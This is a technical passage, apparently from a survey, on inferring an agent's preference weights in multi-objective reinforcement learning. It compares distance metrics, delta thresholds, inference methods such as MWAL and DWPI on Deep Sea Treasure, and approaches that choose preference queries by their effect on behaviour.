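The number of correct identifications rises at first because a larger delta allows more wasted steps. Each wasted step changes the time objective by 1 and leaves the treasure unchanged, so the distance from a trip to its own optimum is the number of wasted steps. A delta of 0 accepts only trips with no wasted steps, a delta of 1 adds those with one, and a delta of 2 accepts all 30 trips.

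Raising delta above 2 can only add wrong matches. At a delta of 3, even a perfect trip to treasure 122 matches the optimum for 124, and vice versa. At 5, every trip to 112, 116, 122 or 124 is ambiguous. At 10, the observer can identify only trips to treasures 1, 34 and 58, whose returns are far from all the others.

The last column falls faster because the treasures that become ambiguous first have wide preference regions. With a delta of 5, the observer identifies 60 per cent of the trips but only 17 per cent of agents with evenly spread weights. A test that counts each treasure once can therefore make a large delta look much safer than it is for a population of agents.

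These thresholds do not apply to squared error. A mean squared error of 5 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of only about 3.16, so it gives 26 correct identifications instead of 18.

### The trip that delta cannot resolve

At a delta of 2, the only ambiguous trip is the one to treasure 122 with two wasted steps. Its return vector is (−19, 122), which is 2 from the optimum for 122 because of the extra steps and 2 from the optimum for 124 because of the smaller treasure. A smaller delta matches the trip to neither optimum and a larger one matches it to both, so no delta gives 30 correct identifications. Choosing the nearest optimum instead of using delta gives the same result, with 29 correct and one tie.

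The general condition from the theory already showed that this failure was possible. With a largest slack of 2, it guarantees a delta only if the separation is more than 4, and here the separation is 2.83. If the submarine never wasted more than one step, the condition would hold and guarantee every delta from 1 up to 1.83, though deltas up to about 2.24 would also work. The guaranteed range is narrower because it allows for the worst case, whereas a wasted step on the way to 122 adds no treasure and so moves the trip only partly towards 124.

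Recording more trips helps if the submarine wastes steps only some of the time. An agent that wastes two steps on half of its trips to the 122 treasure has an average return vector of (−18, 122). This vector is 1 away from the agent's own optimum and 2.24 away from the optimum for the 124 treasure, so a delta of 2 identifies the agent correctly.

The observer could also give a less precise answer. All the other pairs of optimal returns are more than 4 apart, so the observer could combine the regions for 122 and 124 and report only that the weight on treasure is above 1/3. A delta from 2 up to about 2.12 would then be guaranteed to work. If the observer later acts for the agent and picks the wrong one of the two treasures, the loss in utility is only |4w − 2|, which is at most 2 when w is between 1/3 and 1.

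### Scaling each objective by its range

Euclidean distance treats one step as equivalent to one unit of treasure, although the optimal returns span only 18 steps but 123 units of treasure. Dividing each difference by the range of its objective makes the identifications worse, even though it puts both objectives on the same scale.

A trip to treasure 112 with one wasted step has a return vector of (−14, 112). It is one step from its own optimum and four units of treasure from the optimum for 116, so the unscaled distances are 1 and 4. Scaling changes them to 1/18 ≈ 0.056 and 4/123 ≈ 0.033. The trip is then closer to the wrong optimum, so any delta that accepts the right region also accepts the wrong one.

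After scaling, one step counts as much as 123/18, or about 6.8, units of treasure. Since every fault in these demonstrations is a wasted step, the new metric enlarges the differences that the observer wants to ignore. Choosing the nearest optimum now identifies only 23 of the 30 trips correctly. Using a delta identifies at most 18 correctly, at a threshold of about 0.056. That threshold accepts one wasted step, but two of the trips with one wasted step also match another treasure. A threshold large enough to accept two wasted steps reduces the number correct to 16.

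Ignoring time gives the best result. If the observer compares only the value of the treasure, every trip is at distance 0 from its own optimum and at least 2 from all the others. Any delta below 2 then identifies all 30 trips, including the one that Euclidean distance could not resolve. But this works only because the submarine always reaches the optimal treasure for its preference. The best scaling depends on which mistakes the observer expects. If the submarine took the shortest route but sometimes damaged the treasure on arrival, counting steps would be more reliable than comparing the treasure's value.

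### Comparing utility

The ranges of the objectives don't reflect how much the agent values each one. Utility does, but a perfect trip to a different treasure can be closer in utility to the agent's best trip than a wasteful trip to the same treasure is. Suppose an agent's weight on treasure is 0.42, near the middle of the region for 122. Its best trip has a utility of 0.42 × 122 − 0.58 × 17 = 41.38. Wasting two steps on that trip lowers the utility by 2 × 0.58 = 1.16, to 40.22. A perfect trip to 124 has a utility of 41.06, only 0.32 below the best.

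A regret tolerance large enough to accept the careless trip would therefore also accept the policy for 124 and the policy for 116, which loses 0.78. An observer who wants to identify the agent's region would count both as errors. But an observer acting on the agent's behalf would serve it better by going to either treasure without wasting steps than by copying the demonstration exactly.

Comparing the demonstration's own utility with that of each optimal policy gives an even stranger result. The table shows the distance from the careless trip, (−19, 122), to four candidates under each metric.

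| Candidate treasure | Euclidean distance | Range-scaled distance | Difference in utility at w = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 11.66 | 0.343 | 0.72 |
| 116 | 7.81 | 0.282 | 0.38 |
| 122 | 2.00 | 0.111 | 1.16 |
| 124 | 2.00 | 0.016 | 0.84 |

The agent prefers 122, but of the four, 116 is the closest match in utility and 122 is the furthest. The wasted steps lowered the trip's utility to nearly that of a perfect trip to a less valuable treasure. A single utility figure cannot show whether an agent lost utility by wasting steps or by choosing a different treasure.

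Regret is more useful for judging how serious a wrong inference is, especially near a corner weight. If the true weight is 0.06 and the observer infers 0.05, the predicted trip changes from treasure 34 to treasure 1 and the return vector moves by 33.06, but the agent loses only 0.1 in utility (35 × 0.06 − 2).

### Other maps and other mistakes

A delta of 2 is specific to this set of treasure values. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, note that the values vary between publications. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists another convex version, with treasures ranging from 0.7 to 23.7. Two neighbouring treasures in that version are worth 15.1 and 16.1 and take 8 and 9 steps to reach, so their return vectors are only 1.41 apart. A delta of 2 would count perfect trips to these two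 treasures as equivalent. Another researcher therefore can't judge an experiment's threshold knowing only that it used "convex" Deep Sea Treasure.

The original version has the opposite problem. Its two preference regions have optimal return vectors of (−1, 1) and (−19, 124), which are 124.3 apart. Delta could be as large as 122 and still work for a submarine that wastes up to two steps. But a correct identification shows only whether the weight on treasure is above or below about 0.13. With a delta that large, trips to the other eight treasures would also count as matches, although no linear weights make them optimal.

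Discounting also changes the regions. With γ = 0.95 on the map used for the 30 trips, treasure 92 is worth 92 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 61.0 at the start, because its reward arrives at the ninth step. The reward for treasure 124 arrives at the nineteenth step and is worth about 49.3. Treasures 112, 116 and 122 are also worth less than 61.0 and take longer to reach than treasure 92. None of these four treasures would be optimal for any weights, so the two widest regions would disappear.

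Wasted steps are also unusually easy to recognise as mistakes. Cassimon and colleagues prove that a trip in which the submarine bumps into an obstacle is always worse than the same trip without the bump, so it is never another agent's optimal trip. A navigation error, however, can produce a trip that is optimal for an agent with a different preference. Suppose a submarine wants treasure 124 but turns down one column too early and reaches treasure 122 after 17 steps. Its route is optimal for an agent that prefers 122, and its states, actions and rewards are identical to that agent's, so no metric or delta can reveal the mistake from this trip.

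With more objectives, the choice of treasure may not identify the policy. Cassimon and colleagues add fuel as a third objective and let the submarine accelerate, so it can reach the same treasure faster by burning more fuel. Leaving aside a policy that does nothing for 1,000 steps, they find 25 outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. These outcomes involve eight of the treasures, so an observer must distinguish between several ways of reaching the same one. Nine of the 25 lie inside the convex hull, so no linear weights make them the unique best choice.

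If currents sometimes pushed the submarine off course, a single trip would no longer be enough to measure a policy's return. Even if no agent wasted more than one step on average, the guarantee would then require a sampling error below about 0.41.

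## Simulation experiments on metrics and inference accuracy

In the calculation, the observer already had the ten optimal return vectors and only had to match each trip to one of them. Usually the observer also has to find the weights. In 2023, Lu and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on Deep Sea Treasure and on two environments with unknown preference regions. In 2024, they used the same environments with a different kind of flawed demonstration.

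### Two methods that search for the weights

Ikenaga and Arai applied the projection method, the trial-and-error search described earlier, to preference inference in 2018. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the observer chooses weights at random, trains an agent on them, and tries new weights until the difference between the agent's rewards and the demonstrator's converges.

Any weights in the correct region pass this comparison, so the estimate depends on which weights the search reaches first. For treasure 124, every weight from 0.51 to 1.0 is correct, and the method estimated 0.98 from optimal demonstrations and 0.65 from flawed ones.

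Multiplicative-weights apprenticeship learning (MWAL), which Takayama and Arai used in 2022, replaces the random choice with a rule. After each round it multiplies the weight on objective n by

(1 + √(2 log k / N))^−(μₙ − Eₙ),

where k is the number of objectives, N is the total number of rounds, and μₙ and Eₙ are the agent's and the demonstrator's returns on that objective. If the agent earns more than the demonstrator on some objective, the weight on it falls. If the agent earns less, the weight rises.

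Suppose the demonstrator makes a perfect trip to treasure 122. The search has 100 rounds and starts with a weight of 0.75 on treasure. In the first round, the agent goes to treasure 124, which earns 2 more units of treasure and takes 2 more steps. The rule multiplies the weight on treasure by about 0.80 and the weight on time by about 1.25. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives a treasure weight of 0.66. The next two rounds lower it to 0.55 and then 0.44. The agent now goes to treasure 122, and the weights stop changing because its rewards equal the demonstrator's.

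If the demonstrator wastes two steps on the same trip, the search doesn't converge. With a treasure weight of 0.44, the agent reaches treasure 122 two steps sooner than the demonstrator, so the rule lowers the weight on time and raises the weight on treasure, first to 0.496 and then to 0.55. At 0.55 the agent switches to treasure 124, which is 2 units more than the demonstrator collected, so the treasure weight falls back to 0.496. It then alternates between these two values, on either side of the corner at 0.5. MWAL treats every difference in rewards as a difference in preference, so it can't account for carelessness.

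### Training a network to read demonstrations

In dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI), the neural-network method described earlier, Lu and colleagues train an agent that can act on any weights, run it with many different weights, and train a network to predict the weights from the agent's rewards. For Deep Sea Treasure, the agent has a separate table of action values for each pair of weights. For the larger environments, it is a single network that takes the weights as part of its input.

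To infer a new demonstrator's preference, the observer averages the demonstrator's cumulative rewards and passes the average through the second network, which takes less than a second. The search methods must start again for each demonstrator.

The training data also include flawed runs. In 2023, three-quarters of the examples had unnecessary time steps. In 2024, Lu and colleagues made half the demonstrations sub-optimal in a different way. In each state, the agent discards all but its few best actions, then chooses among the rest at random, favouring those with higher estimated values. With values of 5, 4 and 0, an agent that keeps two actions might take the best one 73 per cent of the time and the second-best 27 per cent. (The published formula has a minus sign that would favour the worse action if its parameter β is positive, so either β is negative or the sign is a misprint.)

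A second-best action can be harder to interpret than a wasted step because it can send the submarine down the wrong column, to a treasure that an agent with different weights would prefer.

### Deep Sea Treasure in 2023

The estimates below are the weights on treasure that Lu and colleagues reported in 2023. The flawed demonstrations contain one or two extra steps. Estimates in bold are outside the correct interval.

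| Treasure | Correct interval | Projection, optimal | MWAL, optimal | DWPI, optimal | Projection, flawed | MWAL, flawed | DWPI, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00–0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 34 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | **0.04** | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 58 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | **0.005** | 0.08 |
| 78 | 0.10–0.11 | **0.16** | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
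| 86 | 0.12–0.14 | **0.18** | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 92 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.16 | **0.29** | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.39** | 0.15 |
| 112 | 0.17–0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 116 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 122 | 0.34–0.50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | **0.68** | 0.40 |
| 124 | 0.51–1.0 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Published accuracy | | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 100% |

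The published accuracy of 80 per cent for MWAL on flawed demonstrations does not match the entries above it. Three of the ten estimates are outside their intervals, which gives 70 per cent. The estimate of 0.005 may be a misprint, because it is the only one with three decimal places. A value of 0.085, for example, would be inside the interval and make the accuracy 80 per cent.

Each accuracy figure is based on ten estimates, so one error changes it by 10 percentage points. The projection method scored higher on flawed demonstrations than on optimal ones, but only by one estimate, a difference that the method's random search could easily account for.

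Counting errors also hides how much they cost. For a demonstrator near the middle of each region, MWAL's three errors would lead to very different losses in utility:

| Demonstrator's treasure | True weight | Inferred weight | Predicted treasure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.085 | 0.005 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 92 | 0.155 | 0.39 | 122 | 2.11 |
| 122 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 124 | 0.32 |

The error in the weight is larger for treasure 122 than for treasure 92, but the regret is less than a sixth as large.

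### Why DWPI's estimates lie near the midpoints

All 20 of DWPI's estimates in 2023 are within 0.02 of the middle of the correct interval, while the other methods' estimates are more scattered. DWPI's clustering follows from how the network learns, although Lu and colleagues do not discuss it.

As with treasure 124 earlier, the network has to give one answer g to a demonstration that many different weights w produce. Its average squared error is

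average of (w − g)² = variance of w + (average of w − g)².

The network cannot change the variance, so it does best when g is the average of w. If the training weights are evenly spread over an interval, the average is the midpoint.

Preference regions are convex, so the average of any weights in a region is also in that region. A network that fits its training data well will therefore give a correct answer whenever the demonstration clearly shows which region it came from. This holds for any number of objectives, even if the training weights are unevenly spread. An accuracy of 100 per cent on optimal demonstrations in Deep Sea Treasure is therefore expected if the agent has learned the optimal trips.

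The extra steps in the 2023 demonstrations do not change this, because they alter the time but not the treasure, and the treasure's value alone identifies the region. A network trained on enough examples with wasted steps can learn to give time little importance. In the earlier calculation, an observer who ignored time identified all 30 trips, while one who used Euclidean distance could not. DWPI can in effect learn a suitable metric from its training data, provided the demonstrator makes the same kinds of mistakes as the simulated agent.

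The guarantee fails when demonstrations from several regions look alike. Suppose the training weights are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and agents that prefer treasure 124 turn down too early on a fifth of their trips and collect treasure 122. All other trips to 122 come from agents that prefer it. The network sees individual trips:

| Source of a trip to treasure 122 | Share of these trips | Average weight on treasure |
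|---|---|---|
| Agents that prefer 122 | 62.5% | 0.417 |
| Agents that prefer 124 | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| All agents | 100% | 0.542 |

The network's best answer is 0.542, which is in the region for treasure 124. That region is wrong for most agents that make this trip, including all those that did exactly what they wanted.

The average can even fall in a region that contains none of the agents. In the example with return vectors (4, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 4), suppose an ambiguous recording is equally likely to come from an agent that prefers (4, 0) or one that prefers (0, 4). If the weights are spread evenly within each region, the average weight on the second objective is about 0.48. The optimal policy for that weight is (3, 2), which neither agent would choose.

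An observer who wants to identify the region should train a classifier, which estimates the probability of each region, and choose the most probable one. But the average is the better answer for an observer who will act on the agent's behalf. Utility is linear in the weights, so the expected utility of a policy with return vector V is

E[w · V] = E[w] · V.

The policy with the highest expected utility is therefore the optimal policy for the average weights. For the ambiguous trip to treasure 122, going to 124 has an expected regret of about 0.21, compared with 0.375 for going to 122. Squared-error training can thus make identification less accurate while improving the observer's own decisions.

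### DWPI's advantage under different metrics

In the other two environments, Lu and colleagues could not check whether an estimate was in the right region. Traffic is the road-crossing simulation, where an agent collects two items while cars move along the road. Its five objectives cover time, items, traffic rules, collisions and bumping into walls. In Item Gathering, the agent collects coloured items alongside a second agent whose goal is to collect only the red ones. The six objectives include the other agent's success. Each environment has four typical preferences, such as "always safe" or "generous".

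The 2023 experiments measured the squared error in the inferred weights, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and inferred weights, and the error in utility. The utility error compares a trained agent's average utility over 100 episodes on the true weights with its average over 100 episodes on the inferred weights. The table shows how much lower DWPI's error was than the projection method's.

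| Demonstrations | Squared weight error | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Utility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, optimal | 97.7% | 90.8% | 60.56% |
| Traffic, flawed | 94.13% | 89.55% | 71.87% |
| Item Gathering, optimal | 85.91% | 98.01% | 90.67% |
| Item Gathering, flawed | 83.81% | 96.89% | 99.85% |

DWPI had the lower error under every metric, but the size of its advantage varied greatly. With optimal demonstrations in Traffic, its squared weight error was about 43 times smaller than the projection method's, while its utility error was only about 2.5 times smaller. Part of this gap comes from squaring, since taking the square root reduces the factor of 43 to about 6.6. The remaining gap suggests that many of the projection method's wrong weights still led to fairly similar utility. In Item Gathering, DWPI's advantage was larger on utility than on squared weight error.

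The Kullback–Leibler results depend partly on the arbitrary value that Lu and colleagues substituted for zero weights. They replaced zeros with 0.00001 because the divergence can be infinite when an estimated weight is zero. For the "always safe" preference, the true weight on collisions was 0.44 and the projection method inferred 0. That entry contributes about 4.7 to the divergence from the true weights to the estimate, but would contribute about 2.7 if the replacement value were 0.001.

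The measured inference error also depends on which reference weights are used. In the description of Item Gathering, the "generous" agent has a weight of 0 on red items, but the table of results gives its true weight as 0.11. DWPI inferred 0.09 from optimal demonstrations. Across all six objectives, DWPI's squared error is about 17 times larger against the weights in the description than against those in the table.

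DWPI's estimates for three Item Gathering agents resemble the averaging problem described above. From optimal demonstrations, it inferred weights on red items of 0.07 for the "cooperative" agent (true weight 0.30), 0.09 for the "fair" agent (0.16) and 0.09 for the "generous" agent (0.11). The inferred weights on the other objectives were also nearly identical across the agents. The agents may have earned such similar rewards that the network could not distinguish them, but a poorly trained network could produce the same result.

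MWAL failed more completely in Traffic, where it inferred a weight of at least 0.99 on time for all four preferences from optimal demonstrations. The scale of the objectives may be one reason. With five objectives and 100 rounds, taking 20 more steps than the demonstrator multiplies the weight on time by about 27, while collecting one item too few raises the weight on items by only 18 per cent. In 2024, however, Lu and colleagues found that MWAL captured the general shape of the preferences in Traffic and did well on "always safe", so its performance seems to depend heavily on details of the experiment.

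### The 2024 experiments

In 2024, Lu and colleagues gave every method demonstrations, half of which were sub-optimal. In Deep Sea Treasure, they tested every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, rather than each treasure once. DWPI was again correct every time. They report that its accuracy was 20 per cent higher than the projection method's and 42 per cent higher than MWAL's. The two methods therefore scored 80 and 58 per cent if these figures are percentage points, or about 83 and 70 per cent if they are relative improvements.

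Because the test weights are evenly spaced, the two treasures with the widest regions account for most of the score. Of the 101 weights, 67 belong to treasures 122 and 124, so a method that identified only those two would score 66 per cent. Both search methods did well on these treasures and worse on those with narrow regions in the middle of the list. A score that counted each treasure equally would probably have shown a larger advantage for DWPI.

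For the other two environments, the 2024 paper changed the metric to the squared difference between the cumulative rewards produced by the true and inferred weights. DWPI's error in Traffic was 94.91 per cent lower than the projection method's and 98.12 per cent lower than MWAL's. In Item Gathering it was about 75 per cent lower than both. DWPI also recovered the negative weight of the "competitive" agent, which the projection method missed. The 2023 paper had used a separate flag to indicate the sign of that weight.

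Comparing rewards fits policy equivalence better than comparing weights, but the raw squared difference counts one unit of every objective equally. In Traffic, an agent that takes 20 extra steps has a squared error of 400, while one that has an extra collision has a squared error of 1. The original weights of the "always safe" agent are 1 for a step and 50 for a collision, so under those weights the penalty is 50 for the collision and only 20 for the extra steps.

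The 2024 paper defines delta-equivalence, but its experiments do not test it. Lu and colleagues judge the results in Deep Sea Treasure by the known intervals and those in the other environments by the size of the error. They give no value for delta. Readers also cannot tell from the percentage reductions in error whether an inference would pass a given threshold, because a reduction of 94.91 per cent turns an error of 10 into about 0.5 and an error of 1,000 into about 51.

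The test also favours DWPI because its training and test demonstrations come from the same simulated agent, which makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate, while the projection method and MWAL receive no information about those mistakes. The results therefore show how much an observer can gain by knowing how a demonstrator goes wrong. Lu and colleagues did not test what happens when the observer's model of those mistakes is wrong, for example by training the network on wasted steps and testing it on wrong turns.

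### Rewards or positions as input

Lu and colleagues also tested whether DWPI works better with a different description of the demonstrations. Instead of cumulative rewards, they gave the network the number of times the agent visited each grid position, averaged over 100 runs. They repeated each test with five random seeds.

Rewards gave better accuracy in Deep Sea Treasure, and the two inputs performed similarly in Item Gathering. The paper gives conflicting accounts of Traffic. According to the results section, position counts were more effective, with a slightly larger variance, and the results from rewards included an outlier. But according to the discussion, rewards were more effective in all three environments.

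Positions and rewards both have plausible advantages as inputs. In Deep Sea Treasure, many equally short routes lead to the same treasure, and an agent's choice among them can't be used to infer its weights. A network given positions has to learn to ignore the differences between these routes, whereas the rewards contain only the time and the treasure.

In Traffic, chance affects the rewards more than the route. Two agents may take the same risk on the road, but a car may hit only one of them. If a route carries a 10 per cent risk of one collision, the average number of collisions over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.03, nearly a third of the true average of 0.1. The agent's positions can be the same on every run, and they show directly that it was willing to use the road. This fits the suggestion in the results section that states become more reliable than rewards as an environment becomes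 more random.

The earlier rule that equal visit frequencies guarantee equal returns does not apply here, because it requires frequencies measured over the full state, which in Traffic includes the positions of the cars. Two agents could visit the same squares equally often but have very different numbers of collisions if only one waits for gaps in the traffic. A network that receives only the agent's position cannot distinguish them.

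### Cosine similarity and policy regret

An earlier simulation in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) compared a metric on weights with one on behaviour. Simulated people steered a robot through five randomly generated maps with preferred roads, slow zones, busy areas and areas to avoid. Each person had weights on five features and a level of expertise, which set how randomly they acted. The observer inferred both the weights and the expertise.

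They scored the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. They also calculated what they call policy regret, the average difference between the values of states under the true and estimated preferences, divided by the largest true value.

One method chose among a fixed set of candidate preferences, and the other searched over all possible ones. When the true preference was not among the candidates, the average cosine similarity was 0.88 for the first method and 0.90 for the second, but the first method's policy regret was about 2.5 times the second's. Both methods would have met a requirement that average similarity exceed 0.85, so that test would have missed most of the difference in their performance.

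The number of demonstrations the observer needed also depended on the metric. When the true preference was among the candidates, policy regret was close to zero after about 10 demonstrations, while cosine similarity was still improving. An observer who only wanted to predict behaviour could have stopped earlier than one who wanted accurate weights. For the least expert demonstrators, cosine similarity was lower but policy regret remained near zero, which Carreno-Medrano and colleagues attribute to different preferences producing the same behaviour.

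No cosine threshold can solve this problem. In the mining example, copper weights of 0.57 and 0.60 lead to different sites but have a cosine similarity of 0.998, while weights of 0.60 and 0.95 lead to the same site but have a similarity of only 0.86.

Assumptions about the demonstrator mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. When the observer assumed the wrong level of expertise, policy regret was about 100 times larger than when it inferred expertise along with preferences. The DWPI experiments lack this kind of test.

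### Varying a threshold in offline learning

*Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (January 2024) varies a similarity threshold, although its aim is to train policies. The method partly imitates existing recordings, so a recording from an agent with very different preferences can make the new policy worse.

To estimate a recording's preference, the method divides its return vector by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so (8, 2) becomes (0.8, 0.2). The cosine-distance filter described earlier then keeps the recordings that satisfy

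1 − cosine similarity ≤ 2θ.

With θ = 1, the method keeps every recording, and with θ = 0 it keeps only those whose estimated preference equals the target. Even with θ = 0, every recording helps to train the policy for one preference, because the method picks a recording first and uses that recording's estimated preference as the target.

The experiments compare these two extremes on five simulated robots, using two sets of recordings. One set comes from expert policies, and the other, called amateur data, comes from a mixture of expert and poorer policies. The score is hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible returns the learned policies match or exceed, so higher is better. The table gives the results on amateur data for two imitation methods. The first minimises the squared difference between the learned and recorded actions, and the second uses a diffusion model,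 which can represent several different ways of behaving in the same state.

| Robot (unit of hypervolume) | Squared error, θ = 0 | Squared error, θ = 1 | Diffusion, θ = 0 | Diffusion, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (millions) | 5.49 | 3.78 | 6.13 | 6.15 |
| Swimmer (tens of thousands) | 3.02 | 0.75 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| HalfCheetah (millions) | 5.75 | 3.54 | 5.69 | 5.72 |
| Hopper (tens of millions) | 1.83 | 1.55 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
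| Walker2d (millions) | 4.99 | 2.63 | 4.95 | 4.73 |

With squared error, filtering with the strict threshold raised the score on every robot and roughly quadrupled it on Swimmer. With the diffusion model on amateur data, the filter made little difference, and four of the five robots did slightly better without it. The paper says the filter slightly improved the diffusion model on this data, but that is true only for Walker2d. On expert data, the filter helped the diffusion model on all five robots. The value of a strict threshold therefore depended on the quality of the data and on how well the learner handled conflicting demonstrations.

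Two extremes cannot show which intermediate threshold would work best. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer by training on different fractions of the recordings, always keeping those whose known preferences were nearest to the target. Performance improved gradually as the researchers removed more of the distant recordings. They tested only the two preferences that put all the weight on one objective, and they used the recorded agents' actual preferences, which an observer would not normally know.

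Preferences estimated from returns can also be badly wrong if the objectives have different units. The South site yields 3 kg of copper and 9 kg of zinc, which gives an estimated copper weight of 0.25, correctly below 7/12. If the observer records the copper in grams, the return becomes (3,000, 9) and the estimate rises to 0.997, but an owner who goes south has a copper weight below about 0.0014 in those units. No value of θ corrects this error, because it occurs before the filter compares any preferences.

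## Experiments with preference queries and human judgements

An observer who can ask questions can choose ones that distinguish between the remaining possible preferences, instead of only watching the agent make whatever choices it happens to face. In a preference query, the observer shows a person two behaviours and asks which is better. Each answer makes some preference weights more likely and others less likely. The person can also say that the two behaviours are about equal, which is hard to express through a demonstration.

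### Choosing questions by their effect on behaviour

Observers commonly choose the next question by information gain. They assign a probability to each possible set of weights and ask the question expected to most reduce their uncertainty about the weights. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that this wastes questions, because knowing the weights more precisely may not change the resulting behaviour.

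Suppose only the North and South sites are open, and the observer considers copper weights of 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95 equally likely. An owner with a weight of 0.5 goes south and the other three go north. If owners answer without mistakes, two possible questions compare as follows:

| Question | Weights it separates | Information gain | Chance that two remaining weights agree on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
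| North's (8, 2) or South's (3, 9)? | 0.5 from 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95 | 0.81 bits | 100% |
| 1 kg of copper or 2.5 kg of zinc? | 0.5 and 0.65 from 0.8 and 0.95 | 1 bit | 75% |

The second question has the higher information gain because it splits the weights evenly. But the first question always reveals which site the owner prefers, while the second leaves this unknown if the owner chooses the zinc.

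Ellis and colleagues let the observer choose a measure f that scores how well two reward functions agree in whatever respect matters. For each possible answer to a question, the observer works out what the probabilities would become and draws two sets of weights from them, one of which stands in for the unknown truth. The question's score is the expected value of f for the two draws, averaged over the answers:

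score(Q) = Σ_q E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)].

P(q | Q, w) is the probability that a person with weights w gives answer q to question Q. The expectations use the observer's current probabilities, so one set of samples is enough to score every question. In the example, f is 1 if two weights lead to the same site and 0 otherwise, and the scores are the percentages in the last column.

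Information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of the probability of w after the answer. An observer could also set f to 1 when the optimal policies for w and w′ are delta-equivalent, and stop asking once all the remaining weights lead to policies within delta of each other. Ellis and colleagues did not test this version.

### Three experiments with simulated answers

The experiments tested three other measures. The first is log-likelihood, which scores how well one reward function predicts the choices another would make. The second is the EPIC distance described earlier. The third, called ρ-projection, converts the rewards of a fixed set of runs into probabilities and compares those probabilities.

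In each experiment, the observer asked questions in one setting and used the learned reward in another:

| Experiment | Setting for questions | Setting for use | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Runs with 15 random features | Same features, but ten of them always close to −1 or 1 | 50 |
| Feeding a patient | One model of robot arm | A different model of arm | 100 |
| Quality of writing | Reddit comments on veterinary questions | Reddit comments on philosophy | 50 |

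On the synthetic data, log-likelihood and ρ-projection both outperformed information gain, and each did best when the results were scored by that same measure. In the feeding task, where the observer had to learn the right position for the spoon, log-likelihood, ρ-projection and EPIC all outperformed information gain. EPIC was used only here because it needs rewards for individual transitions, which the other tasks don't provide. In the writing task, log-likelihood and ρ-projection again outperformed information gain, but after the first few questions log-likelihood was ahead even when scored by ρ-projection. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the questions were chosen one at a time, without planning ahead.

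The reported improvement over information gain is up to 85 per cent, which is a best case, not an average. All the answers, including those in the writing task, came from a simulated person who chose the better option about 95 per cent of the time. In that task, people wrote the comments, but the "views" on good writing were 50 random sets of weights on features such as sentiment and readability.

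Besides focusing on behaviour, the method had the advantage that its measures used examples from the second setting, while information gain used nothing from that setting. All three experiments involved a change of setting, so they cannot show how much of the improvement would remain if the observer asked questions and used the reward in the same setting.

### Equivalence regions in path planning

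Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, also choose questions by their effect on behaviour. Their robot drives through a factory, following rules that a user has drawn on a map, such as one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. The user would let the robot break some rules if that saved enough time. Each rule therefore has a hidden weight, measured in time, and the cost of a path is its travel time plus the weights of the rules it breaks.

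Two sets of weights are equivalent if the same path is optimal for both. An equivalence region is therefore a preference region defined by a path rather than a return vector. The observer keeps one probability for each region instead of trying to find the exact weights.

Suppose there are four equally likely regions, and users answer in line with their weights 90 per cent of the time. The observer asks whether path A is better than path B. All the weights in two of the regions favour A, all those in the third favour B, and the fourth contains weights of both kinds. If the user chooses A, the observer multiplies the four probabilities by 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, then rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.375, 0.375, 0.04 and 0.21.

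Wilde and colleagues compared their method with volume removal, which asks the question that should eliminate the largest volume of possible weights. They recruited people to draw the rules but simulated the answers. In 180 trials of 30 questions each, their method converged on the correct region 70 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for volume removal. The median probability of the correct region passed 0.5 at question 17 and 0.9 by question 21 with their method, but never passed 0.2 with volume removal.

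Volume removal is less effective because regions differ greatly in size. Suppose an observer of Deep Sea Treasure knows that the weight on treasure is above 1/3, so only treasures 122 and 124 remain possible. Asking whether the weight is above 2/3 divides the remaining weights in half, but if the answer is no, both treasures are still possible. Asking whether it is above 1/2 divides them less evenly but identifies the treasure.

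The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of rules, so Wilde and colleagues find regions by sampling and may miss some. In their simulations, it made little difference if the observer misjudged the user's accuracy by 0.1, but the accuracy itself mattered. With 52 rules and a user who was right 70 per cent of the time, the observer learned little in 20 questions.

These regions correspond to a delta of zero, so two paths that differ only by a slight detour count as different. Wilde and colleagues suggest a measure of path similarity as future work.

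*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) takes the size of the difference into account. Its method looks for two likely sets of weights where mistaking one for the other would lose a lot of return, and asks the user to compare their optimal paths. In the example with return vectors (4, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 4), confusing weights of 0.2 and 0.8 loses 2.4 in weighted return, whichever is true. Confusing 0.2 and 0.5 loses at most 0.5. If all three weights are equally likely, the observer asks the user to choose between (4, 0) and (0, 4).

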